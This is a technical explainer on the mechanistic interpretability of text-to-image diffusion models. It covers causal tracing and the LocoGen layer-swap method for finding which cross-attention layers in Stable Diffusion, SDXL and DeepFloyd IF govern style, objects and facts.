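# Which cross-attention layers control style, objects and facts in Stable Diffusion models and DeepFloyd

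## How does a prompt reach the image in these models?

Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL and DeepFloyd IF are text-to-image diffusion models, neural networks that produce a picture from a written description called the prompt. The prompt influences the picture through 16 to 70 separate cross-attention layers, depending on the model. Because the layers are separate, anyone can test a few of them apart from the rest. Research since 2023 suggests that a few of these layers can determine whether a picture shows Van Gogh's brushwork, a particular cartoon dog or one president instead of another.

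### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often around 50. At each step, a denoising network takes in the noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise in the image. A fixed rule subtracts part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner image goes into the next step. The network learns from captioned pictures. Training adds known noise to a picture and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the added and predicted noise.

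Stable Diffusion and SDXL carry out these steps on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. For an image 512 pixels wide, Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent is a 64×64 grid. DeepFloyd IF works directly on pixels. According to the developers' model card, which PaddleNLP reproduces, the first stage generates a 64×64-pixel image, and two further stages enlarge it to 256×256 and then 1024×1024.

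The denoising network in all these models is a U-Net. Its down blocks shrink the grid, a middle block processes it at its smallest size, and its up blocks enlarge it again. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the grid shrinks from 64×64 through 32×32 and 16×16 to 8×8 before it is enlarged. *SD-Acc* (2025) singles out skip connections as the U-Net's distinguishing feature. They pass the output of each down block to the matching up block, so that fine detail isn't lost when the grid shrinks. Each position covers a patch of the final image 8 pixels wide on the 64×64 grid and 64 pixels wide on the 8×8 grid.

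Left to itself, the network follows the prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. At every step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big)$$

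Here $z_t$ is the image at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding of the prompt, $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. With $s = 1$ the formula returns the plain prediction for the prompt. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the model of that name, sets the scale to 8 for its comparison pictures. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) gives the formula in this form. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), the central study of controlling layers, puts the prompted prediction first and multiplies the difference by $\alpha = s - 1$, which gives the same result. Both forms multiply by $s$ any change that a different text embedding makes to the prompted prediction.

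### Inside a cross-attention layer

Before the first denoising step, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds an end marker. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the result, called the text embedding, is a table of 77 vectors with 768 numbers each, with padding in the places the prompt leaves empty.

A cross-attention layer combines the text embedding $c$ with the current image representation $h$, which holds one vector per grid position. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, give the standard form. Three learned weight matrices produce queries, keys and values:

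$$Q = hW^Q, \qquad K = cW^K, \qquad V = cW^V$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A 16×16 grid has 256 image positions, each with its own query. The layer takes the dot product of each query with the keys of all 77 tokens and divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query. The softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the 77 value vectors. If most of the weight for a position in the sky is on the token "gogh", that position receives mostly the value vector of "gogh".

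The text enters a cross-attention layer only through the key and value matrices. The queries come from the image, which the prompt has already shaped in earlier layers and steps. A layer that receives a different prompt therefore still works on an image influenced by the original prompt, which limits how far we can attribute a result to that layer alone.

Each cross-attention layer has its own key and value matrices, but all the layers normally receive the same text embedding. Any layer can take any embedding of the right size, so an experimenter can give one layer a different prompt without retraining the model. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) did this with Stable Diffusion. They gave the layers on the coarse grids the prompt "green lizard" and the layers on the fine grids "red cube", and the model drew a red lizard. When they exchanged the prompts, it drew a green cube. LocoGen,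 the search procedure of Basu and colleagues, makes the same kind of swap in short runs of adjacent layers.

Podell and colleagues explain that SDXL also receives a single vector summarising the whole prompt, outside the cross-attention layers. DeepFloyd IF's model card likewise mentions attention pooling alongside cross-attention. Swapping the prompt only in the cross-attention layers leaves this second route unchanged. DeepFloyd's layers also mix keys and values from the image with those from the text.

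### The models and the order of their layers

| Model | Release | Text encoder | Numbers per token vector | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP ViT-L | 768 | 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1024 | 16 |
| SDXL | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 2048 | 70 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2023 | T5 | 4096 | 22 |

CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The Stable Diffusion models use only its text network. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and T5 is a Google language model trained only on text. SDXL joins the vectors from its two text encoders end to end, 768 numbers from one and 1,280 from the other.

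The layer counts agree across independent sources. Voynov and colleagues count 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which shares its architecture with 1.5, and the listings in Basu and colleagues' appendix give 16 for both 1.5 and 2.1. Staniszewski and colleagues report 70 for SDXL and 22 for DeepFloyd IF. The configuration files lead to the same totals and also fix the order of the layers:

| Model | Down blocks | Middle block | Up blocks |
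|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | 1–2 (64×64), 3–4 (32×32), 5–6 (16×16) | 7 (8×8) | 8–10 (16×16), 11–13 (32×32), 14–16 (64×64) |
| SDXL | 1–4 (64×64), 5–24 (32×32) | 25–34 (32×32) | 35–64 (32×32), 65–70 (64×64) |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1–3 (32×32), 4–6 (16×16), 7–9 (8×8) | 10 (8×8) | 11–14 (8×8), 15–18 (16×16), 19–22 (32×32) |

The grid sizes for Stable Diffusion assume a picture 512 pixels wide, and those for SDXL a picture of 1,024.

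In the Stable Diffusion 1 file on Hugging Face, the site that hosts these models, the three finest levels have cross-attention on the way down and on the way up, and the coarsest level has it only in the middle block. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, places the attention mainly at the lower resolutions and says the finest stages often have none, which does not match that file. SDXL does follow that pattern. Its designers removed the coarsest level, left the finest without cross-attention and moved most of the computation to the 32×32 grid, which has 60 of the 70 cross-attention layers. A copy of the SDXL file on Hugging Face shows stacks of two layers on the 64×64 grid and stacks of ten on the 32×32 grid. Some papers count the eleven stacks instead of the single layers. *One-Step is Enough* (2024), for example, refers to 11 transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo, a faster version of the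 model. The Hugging Face file for the first stage of DeepFloyd IF, which draws the 64-pixel picture, lists three layers in each of three down blocks, one in the middle and four in each of three up blocks. Basu and colleagues' listing for DeepFloyd has the same layout.

The same layer number can mean different things in the literature. The table above numbers layers from 1, as do the formulas of Basu and colleagues. Their appendix also describes layer 8 to the end of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as nine layers, which is correct only if the count starts at 1. However, the listings in the same appendix start at 0 and number each layer's key and value matrices separately. Entry 8 in those listings is the key matrix of the fifth layer, in a down block, whereas layer 8 is the first layer in the up blocks.

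These models are three to four years old, and image generation has since moved from U-Nets to transformers (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). Researchers still use the older models because they can compare new results directly with earlier ones, especially in concept erasure, which tries to make a model unable to draw a given thing. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls Stable Diffusion 1.4 the most widely used model in earlier studies of concept erasure, and *HOSE* (November 2026) reports all its experiments on that model to keep comparisons fair. Researchers also still prompt layer by layer, as in *Abstract-LoRA* (Hu, 2026), which gives single blocks of SDXL a different prompt to see what each one affects.

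### Which tokens can carry "Van Gogh"

The text encoders CLIP and OpenCLIP use causal attention, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. T5 uses bidirectional attention, so every token's vector can depend on the whole prompt. This difference matters for any method that looks for an artist or a person in one token's vector.

CLIP uses causal attention, so each token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "a house in the style of van gogh", the vector for "house" is therefore the same whether the prompt goes on to name Van Gogh or Monet, and the vector for "van" doesn't reflect "gogh". Only "gogh", the end marker and the padding after it can carry the full name. In T5, any token can carry it, including "house" and "style". Basu and colleagues show an attention map from T5's last layer for this prompt, in which words attend substantially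 to later words.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens carry the information by keeping the vectors of selected tokens, replacing all the others with padding vectors, and generating an image from the result. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP-type encoders, the end marker alone produced an image that matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full prompt. When one ordinary token was enough to produce the thing its phrase described, it was usually the last token of the phrase. But 55% of words and phrases had no such token, compared with 11% in FLUX, a newer model that relies mainly on T5. Part of that gap may come from the method, since replacing every other token also removes the end marker, on which CLIP depends heavily.

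In FLUX, the token that carried a phrase could be anywhere in it. Later words could also change earlier ones. Given a prompt about a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station, the model drew a zebra crossing. It drew the animal once the experimenters replaced the vectors for "standing zebra" with ones encoded without the rest of the sentence. But in 89% of the pairs of words or phrases tested, neither showed up in a picture drawn from the other. Bidirectional attention thus allows "house" to carry Van Gogh's style, but these results give no reason to assume it usually does. The results come from FLUX and SDXL-Turbo, and the study did not include Stable Diffusion 1.5 or DeepFloyd IF.

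### Style, object and fact

Basu and colleagues test three attributes and define each with pairs of prompts, one original and one altered. They give the altered prompt to the few layers under test and the original to the rest.

| Attribute | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "A house in the style of Van Gogh" | "a painting" |
| Object | "snoopy", "r2d2", "nemo", "cat" | "dog", "robot", "fish", "dog" |
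| Fact | "The President of the United States", "The British Monarch" | "Joe Biden", "Prince Charles" |

Style here means the recognisable manner of a named artist, such as Monet or Salvador Dalí. Some related work uses the word more broadly. Voynov and colleagues count "oil painting" and "vector art" as styles and treat colour as a separate attribute, so a layer that matters for style in one study may not matter for it in the other.

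Most of the objects are trademarked characters, and the altered prompt replaces each one with an ordinary member of its kind. The cat is the exception and becomes a different animal.

In this literature, a fact is only who holds a named office. The altered prompt names the person who held the office at the time of the study, and the test is whether that person appears in the image. For style, the test is whether the style disappears. One of the two answers is now out of date because Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

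## Why does tracing knowledge to the text encoder fail in SDXL and DeepFloyd?

Causal tracing is one way to look for an attribute inside these models. It involves corrupting the input, restoring one internal activation at a time and checking which restoration brings the output back. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the method from language model research to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found a single place in the text encoder where restoring the activation brought the output back. Basu and colleagues (2024) repeated the search on newer models and found no such place in SDXL or DeepFloyd IF.

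### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing compares three kinds of run. Take the prompt "airplane in the style of Van Gogh".

In the clean run, the model generates an image from the prompt, and the experimenter stores the output of every layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh" before the text encoder processes them, and the style disappears from the image. The restored run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one layer's output with the output stored from the clean run. If Van Gogh's style returns, that layer is called a causal state. The experimenter repeats the restored run for each layer.

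In the U-Net, the experimenter replaces a layer's whole output at every denoising step. In the text encoder, the experimenter restores a layer's output at only one token, so "gogh" and "airplane" are tested separately within the same layer.

To score the result, Basu and colleagues (2023) use CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches a text. For a layer $a$ and a caption $c$, the indirect effect is

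$$\text{IE}(a) = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}_a, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}}, c)\,\right|$$

where $x^{\text{restored}}_a$ is the picture from the restored run and $x^{\text{corr}}$ the picture from the corrupted run. The effect is indirect because it covers only the part of the prompt's influence that passes through layer $a$. Taken literally, the absolute value would also reward a layer that made the picture worse. In practice this doesn't matter, because the corrupted score is the same for every layer and the experimenters rank layers by the restored score alone.

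Tracing still requires a cut-off between causal and non-causal layers. For each attribute, people marked which restored pictures matched the caption for ten prompts. The experimenters kept the states that worked for all ten, averaged the CLIP-Score of each state, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of captions. That set had 168 captions for objects, 560 for style, 560 for colour and 56 for actions such as "a giraffe eating". It had no captions for facts, so the 2023 tracing results don't cover office-holders.

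### One state in the text encoder, many in the U-Net

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 blocks. Each contains a self-attention layer, in which tokens exchange information, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Among these 24 layers, Basu and colleagues (2023) found one causal state, which was in the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject for all four attributes.

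Basu's slides, *Interpretable Generative AI*, illustrate this with the prompt "Photo of a bottle in a room". Restoring the first self-attention layer at the token "bottle" brings the bottle back, but restoring the ninth does not, at any token. Weight edits supported this result. The experimenters' editing method, DiffQuickFix, removed concepts when they applied it to the first self-attention layer but failed on the eleven later ones. In language models, earlier tracing had instead pointed to perceptrons in the middle layers.

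The position of this state fits the way CLIP processes a prompt. Later tokens, including the end marker, collect information from "bottle" layer by layer. If "bottle" is restored in the first layer, they can all collect the clean version. By the ninth layer they have already absorbed the noise, so restoring "bottle" alone leaves the end marker damaged. This would also explain how one subject token can be decisive at the start of the encoder when the end marker carries most of the prompt at the end, as Kaplan and colleagues found in SDXL-Turbo. However, the first self-attention layer comes directly after the noise, so restoring it nearly undoes the corruption. That layer may not be where the model stores what a bottle looks like.

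More recently, *TIE* (2026) also gave the first attention layer of CLIP text encoders a special role, using its attention as a signal of how strongly an attribute is bound to its object. This is a measurement of attention, not a restoration experiment.

The U-Net gave a very different picture. Basu and colleagues (2023) traced 70 layers there, of which only 16 are cross-attention layers. (SDXL's 70, by contrast, are all cross-attention layers.) The causal states were scattered across the network, most densely in the up blocks, and they differed by attribute:

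| Layer restored in the U-Net | Attributes it brought back |
|---|---|
| First self-attention layer | Style, but not objects, colour or action |
| Cross-attention layer in the middle block | Action, but not the other three |
| A residual block in the second down block | Objects; according to Basu's slides, all four attributes |

Residual blocks process the image with convolutions and do not take in the text embedding. The experimenters were surprised to find much of the causal effect in these blocks and in self-attention, while cross-attention layers mattered little apart from exceptions like the one in the table. Restoring clean text at one cross-attention layer may be too little to have much effect, because the 15 others still take in corrupted text. A few cross-attention layers may therefore still control an attribute, even though these results seem to conflict with that idea.

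Basu and colleagues (2023) also restored the residual block from the table while replacing the entire text embedding with noise in every later cross-attention layer. In their examples, the right object still appeared. The model no longer needed the text, presumably because the copied activation already contained the object's outline from the clean run. A causal state in the U-Net can therefore carry a partly formed image without being where the model turns the word into a shape.

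### The same search in newer models

Basu and colleagues (2024) extended the tracing to Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney. Their conference poster gives the number of U-Net layers for three of these models.

| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the text encoder | U-Net layers traced | Causal states in the U-Net |
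|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One CLIP | Yes | 70 | Many, differing by attribute |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One OpenCLIP | Yes | 70 | Many |
| SDXL | CLIP and OpenCLIP | No | 227 | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd IF | T5 | No | 163 | No strong ones |

The evidence for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 is weaker than it appears in the table. It comes from sample pictures in the appendix of the 2023 paper, which cover only three of the encoder's 46 layers. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought the subject back, but restoring the fourth or tenth did not.

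The U-Net result for SDXL is also less clear than it looks. Five per cent of 227 layers is about 11, and the main text of the 2024 paper calls this distribution "extremely sparse". The appendix, in its tracing for objects, calls it only "slightly sparse" compared with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The paper gives no percentage for the Stable Diffusion models, so it is uncertain how much sparser SDXL is. Some extra sparsity would be unsurprising in a larger network, where each layer does a smaller share of the work. But network size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFloyd IF has fewer layers than SDXL and no strong causal state.

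### Does a single state require a single CLIP encoder?

Basu and colleagues (2024) conclude that a unique causal state arises only when a model uses a CLIP text encoder by itself. Their results all fit this conclusion, but there are few of them. OpenJourney is built on Stable Diffusion, so the comparison is effectively between two CLIP-type encoders with a unique causal state and two models without a unique causal state. SDXL differs from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in its U-Net and its extra summary vector as well as in the number of encoders. DeepFloyd IF differs in even more ways, including its bidirectional, text-only encoder and its pixel-based U-Net.

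For SDXL, the second encoder is a plausible cause. If $c_1$ is the part of the joined text embedding that comes from CLIP and $c_2$ the part from OpenCLIP, we can split each key matrix into the rows that multiply $c_1$ and the rows that multiply $c_2$:

$$K = cW^K = c_1W^K_1 + c_2W^K_2$$

The same holds for the values. Every key and value is thus a sum of two contributions, and restoring a layer in one encoder repairs only one of them. What follows depends on where the noise went and on what the U-Net needs:

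- If the noise went into only one encoder, the other could still supply Van Gogh's style, and there would be little to restore.
- If the noise went into both and the U-Net needs both contributions, no restoration in a single encoder would be enough.
- If the noise went into both and either contribution is enough, tracing should find two causal states, one in each encoder.

The poster's summary, that there is no localization in the text encoder, is evidence against two separate states. But the 2024 paper doesn't specify how the noise was divided between the encoders, so the other two possibilities remain open. According to *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), the summary vector comes from the OpenCLIP encoder, so a repair in the CLIP encoder also leaves that vector corrupted. A simple test would be to restore the first self-attention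 layer in both encoders at once. If the style came back, the single state would have become a pair, one in each encoder. Neither tracing paper reports this experiment.

DeepFloyd IF has only one encoder, so it needs a different explanation. The usual suggestion is that T5 spreads information over many tokens. Basu and colleagues (2024) propose this as a hypothesis for why their weight edits fail in DeepFloyd, but they don't use it to explain the tracing results.

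Direct evidence on how T5 distributes information comes from FLUX, and it only partly supports the suggestion. Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two tokens usually carry a whole phrase. When they blanked out all the tokens that could not produce their phrase alone, 98% of the prompts that had worked before still worked, so T5's output seems fairly concentrated. But the position of the decisive token varies, which could make causal tracing fail for a different reason. The 2023 procedure set its threshold using only states that worked for all ten prompts. A decisive state whose position changes between prompts would not meet that requirement, even if every prompt had such a state.

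The knowledge that tracing misses is unlikely to be in the padding after the prompt. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six models by generating images from either the prompt's own tokens or the padding alone. In models whose text encoder was frozen while the image network was trained, images from the padding barely matched the prompt, while images from the prompt's own tokens were almost indistinguishable from normal ones. This held for Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX. DeepFloyd IF also has a frozen T5 encoder, but the study did not include it.

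T5 may instead retrieve knowledge gradually across its layers. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) compared the text encoders of DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 2.1, two of the models in the tracing study. It took the text representation from every fourth layer, applied the final normalisation step and used the U-Net to generate an image from the result. For an uncommon animal, the images from successive T5 layers showed first an unspecified animal, then a mammal, then the right species. In CLIP, the first layer that produced a meaningful image already showed something close to the right animal, and later layers mostly refined it. For celebrities, a general human form appeared first, and faces became recognisable only in the final layers.

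If T5 builds up a concept over many layers, that would explain why restoring any single layer doesn't bring it back. But this evidence is indirect, because Toker and colleagues did not corrupt or restore anything. Their contrast between the two encoders rests on looking at examples, since the measured curves for uncommon animals had a similar shape in both. They also list architecture, training objective and training data as possible causes of the differences, and the comparison cannot separate these.

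None of these explanations has therefore been tested directly in SDXL or DeepFloyd. The evidence for T5 concerns how the encoder represents concepts in general, and the explanation based on SDXL's two encoders rests only on the model's architecture. A better test of the CLIP hypothesis would change one thing at a time, for example by training the same U-Net once with one CLIP encoder and once with two.

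### Why a layer can matter without restoring the picture

Causal tracing tests whether restoring one clean layer is enough to repair a corrupted run. A layer can fail that test and still be essential. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to these methods, explains why with a small circuit in which component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Tracing therefore finds only C, although damaging either A or B in a clean run would break the circuit.

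The same can happen in a U-Net. Suppose Van Gogh's style appears only when two neighbouring cross-attention layers both receive the words "Van Gogh". Restoring only one layer leaves the other with corrupted text, so tracing would classify both as non-causal. But if the experimenter starts with the clean prompt and gives both layers "a painting" instead, the style disappears.

Restoration works better in the opposite case, where either of two components is enough, because restoring one brings the output back, whereas damaging one in a clean run changes nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, accordingly treats restoration as a test of whether a component is sufficient and damage as a test of whether it is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, adds that restoration can mislead because the clean activation may not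 fit the corrupted activations around it, and because the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many activations. It recommends combining restoration with experiments that remove components.

No single restoration in the text encoder was enough to repair the image in SDXL or DeepFloyd IF, and in DeepFloyd the same was true of the U-Net. A few layers could therefore still control style, objects or facts in these models. LocoGen doesn't need such a repair because it measures direct effects, changing the prompt in several neighbouring layers at once.

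## How does giving a few layers a different prompt show what they control?

LocoGen gives a short run of adjacent cross-attention layers an altered prompt that lacks the attribute under test, while the other layers still receive the original prompt. If Van Gogh's brushwork disappears from the picture, for example, the brushwork depended on what those layers received from the original prompt. Basu and colleagues (2024) developed LocoGen as a single method that would work across all these models, including SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, where causal tracing had failed.

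### Changing the prompt in a few layers

The text encoder turns the original prompt into a text embedding $c$ and the altered prompt into a second embedding $c'$. The experimenter then picks a set $\mathcal{L}$ of cross-attention layers. Each layer $j$ computes its keys and values as usual, but from an embedding $c_j$ that depends on whether the layer is in the set:

$$K_j = c_jW^K_j, \qquad V_j = c_jW^V_j, \qquad c_j = \begin{cases} c' & \text{if } j \in \mathcal{L} \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

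The weights and starting noise stay the same. With the same prompt, a diffusion model produces a different image from each sample of noise, so if the noise changed too, it would be unclear whether the noise or the prompt swap had changed the image.

In the formula for classifier-free guidance, the swap affects only the prediction made with a prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, c', \mathcal{L}, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big)$$

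Guidance amplifies the effect of swapping the prompt in a few layers, by a factor of 7.5 at the scale Voynov and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each denoising step also passes its slightly different image to the next.

LocoGen changes the keys and the values together. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) found that the values control an object's shape and appearance, while the keys hardly affect them. LocoGen's results therefore probably reflect the value matrices more than the key matrices. Changing both still helps when the prompts differ in length. "Gogh" is the eighth word of "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and "a painting" has only padding in that place. If only the values changed, an image position that put most of its weight on "Gogh" would receive mostly padding.

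Every cross-attention layer normally receives the same text embedding, so feeding $c'$ into a layer has the same effect as copying in keys and values stored from a full run on the altered prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) call the first method "injection" and the second "patching". They use injection for SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, but need patching for Stable Diffusion 3. Its joint attention changes the text representation from layer to layer, so layers in the middle of the network never receive the encoder's original output.

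*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) replaced LocoGen's search for the same reason when it adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Using 100 ordinary captions, the paper set the keys and values to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP-Score fell. This test shows which layers matter for following a prompt in general, but it can't separate style from objects because zeroing removes everything the layers take from the text.

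### What kind of effect this is

Basu and colleagues say that LocoGen measures a direct effect, while causal tracing measures an indirect one. LocoGen changes only the text that a U-Net layer receives, so its result concerns what the layer takes from the prompt. Causal tracing can instead copy a partly formed image into the layer.

"Direct effect" has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation. Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. To isolate the pill's direct effect, we would compare women with and without the pill while holding pregnancy constant. The equivalent in a U-Net would be to hold the image representation constant in all the later layers, but then a change in layer 8 could not reach the picture.

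In LocoGen, everything computed after the swap can change in response to it. If layers 8 and 9 receive "a painting", layer 10 still receives the Van Gogh prompt, but its queries come from an image that layers 8 and 9 have already changed. Pearl calls this kind of quantity a path-specific effect, in which a change travels along chosen paths while every other input keeps its original value. Here the paths lead from the prompt through the key and value matrices of the chosen layers, then through the rest of the network and all later steps.

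Saying that layers 8 and 9 "control" Van Gogh's style would mean that the cue for the style enters the image there. The brushstrokes themselves may take shape in later layers.

### Searching for the layers

LocoGen repeats the swap along the whole network. Let $M$ be the number of cross-attention layers, $m$ the number of consecutive layers in the run, and $l$ the run's first layer.

1. Collect $N$ pairs of prompts for one attribute, each with an original and an altered prompt.
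2. Choose a width $m$.
3. For every starting layer $l$ from 1 to $M - m + 1$, give layers $l$ to $l + m - 1$ the altered prompts and generate $N$ images, one for each pair.
4. Compute the CLIP-Score of each image and average the $N$ scores for each starting layer.
5. Select the starting layer with the lowest average for style and objects, or the highest for facts.
6. Keep the smallest $m$ whose best run passes a threshold.

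The score in step 4 compares the image with a different text depending on the attribute. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the image for pair $i$ and starting layer $l$, and $T_i$ and $T'_i$ are the original and altered prompts, the selected layer is

$$l^* = \arg\min_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\big(x_i^{(l)}, T_i\big) \quad \text{for style and objects,}$$

$$l^* = \arg\max_l \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\big(x_i^{(l)}, T'_i\big) \quad \text{for facts.}$$

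The published paper contains two mistakes that could mislead anyone who reimplements the search. Its text uses the minimum score for facts as well, but its pseudocode uses the maximum, which must be right because the picture should come to resemble the person in the altered prompt. The loop in the pseudocode also ends at $M - m$, one position too early, so in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with $m = 2$, layers 15 and 16 would never receive the altered prompt together.

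With that model and width, the original prompt might be "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and the altered one "a painting". For the first image, layers 1 and 2 receive "a painting" and layers 3 to 16 receive the Van Gogh prompt. For the second image, layers 2 and 3 receive "a painting", and so on up to layers 15 and 16. This produces 15 versions of the house. If 14 of them still have Van Gogh's swirling strokes and one looks like an ordinary painting, that one will match the original prompt least, so its starting layer has the lowest score. A single house could be misleading, so the search averages over many prompts. The examples on Basu and colleagues' poster also include a town in the style of Monet and a tree in the style of Van Gogh.

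### How many layers to change

The score alone can't determine the width. If all 16 layers received "a painting", Van Gogh's style would certainly disappear, but we would learn nothing about where its cue enters. LocoGen therefore searches for the smallest sufficient width. Basu and colleagues settled on $m = 2$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then searched only locally for a suitable width in the other models. They used five layers for SDXL.

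The threshold matters a lot because some starting layer always has the lowest score, even if every layer contributes equally to a style and the differences between scores are small and accidental. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns of a related problem with cut-offs in general. When many components contribute, the one that happens to move the result past the cut-off can look like the only one that matters. Basu and colleagues don't give a value for their threshold, so readers can't check how close other widths or starting layers came to passing it.

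A later study of music models shows how to make such a cut-off explicit. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, gave one cross-attention layer a prompt with a musical concept, such as a female voice, and all the others a prompt with its counterpart, such as a male voice. They expressed each layer's effect as a fraction of the largest possible change:

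$$I(l) = \frac{\text{score with the concept in layer } l \text{ only} - \text{score with it in no layer}}{\text{score with the concept in all layers} - \text{score with it in no layer}}$$

A value of 0 means the layer has no effect, and 1 means it has as much effect as changing the whole prompt. They counted a layer as functional if its value was at least 0.10, and generated images for each prompt from eight noise samples. The same fraction would work for LocoGen, and would make results from different models easier to compare than raw CLIP-Scores, which depend on how well a model follows the prompt.

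LocoGen scores only the attribute, not how well the rest of the picture is preserved. Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) measured both when looking for the layers that control the writing in an image, such as the word on a sign. Changing too few layers left the old word in place, while changing too many made the rest of the picture less like the original. In one example, fish disappeared, and in another, Japanese characters appeared on a robot's chest. Avoiding these side effects is a practical reason to prefer the smallest width, in addition to locating the attribute precisely.

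### What a search over adjacent layers can miss

Restricting the search to adjacent layers makes it affordable.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Width | Runs of adjacent layers | All possible sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 15 | 120 |
| SDXL | 70 | 5 | 66 | 12,103,014 |

With ten pairs of prompts, the SDXL search takes 660 images, while testing every set of five layers would take about 121 million. Even trying all widths from one to five takes only 340 runs per prompt pair.

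LocoGen can't locate an attribute whose cue enters through layers far apart, because it tests only short runs of consecutive layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, layers 1, 2 and 14 to 16 all work on the finest grid, but no short run includes layers from both ends of the network.

Voynov and colleagues gave all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 one prompt, such as "Blue car, impressionism", then switched a growing group of layers to another, such as "Red house, graffiti", beginning in the middle of the U-Net. They used 64 pairs of prompts, with eight images for each pair and group of layers, and compared the images with the words for object, colour and style separately. The object changed as soon as the coarse layers received the new prompt, but the colour changed only when all 16 layers had received it.

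However, the second-largest group was layers 5 to 10, so the last step added ten layers at once (1 to 4 and 11 to 16). Colour may depend on all ten or on only a few, perhaps at one end of the network. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, and neither would a LocoGen search of width two if both ends were involved.

Searches that test layers one at a time don't assume adjacency, and so far their results mostly support it. Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) tested each of SDXL's 70 layers alone, and the three with the strongest effect on writing were neighbours. In the audio study, the functional layers were adjacent in all three models, including seven neighbouring layers out of 64 in the one with a U-Net. These studies concern writing and music, so they make adjacency plausible for style, objects and facts without establishing it. Testing single layers can also miss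 a style that disappears only when two layers both lose the cue. Pearl's analysis explains why this can happen, since the effects along separate paths in a nonlinear system need not add up to the total effect.

### What the prompt pairs compare

A swap can only reveal layers that respond to the difference between its two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends changing as little as possible when searching for components. Hu follows this principle in SDXL by using "A woman taking a selfie in a plain background" and the same sentence with "man", so any difference in the result should come from that word.

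The prompt pairs for style in Basu and colleagues' study are less closely matched, and their wording varies. The altered prompt is "a painting" in the appendix and "a painting of a house" in the poster, while the main text describes the object as "in the style of painting". The wording matters because the score measures similarity to the whole original prompt. "A painting" removes both Van Gogh and the house, so a layer that controls the house could lower the score as much as one that controls the style. A fall in the score is better evidence about style when the altered prompt is "a painting of a house", because the house stays in the prompt.

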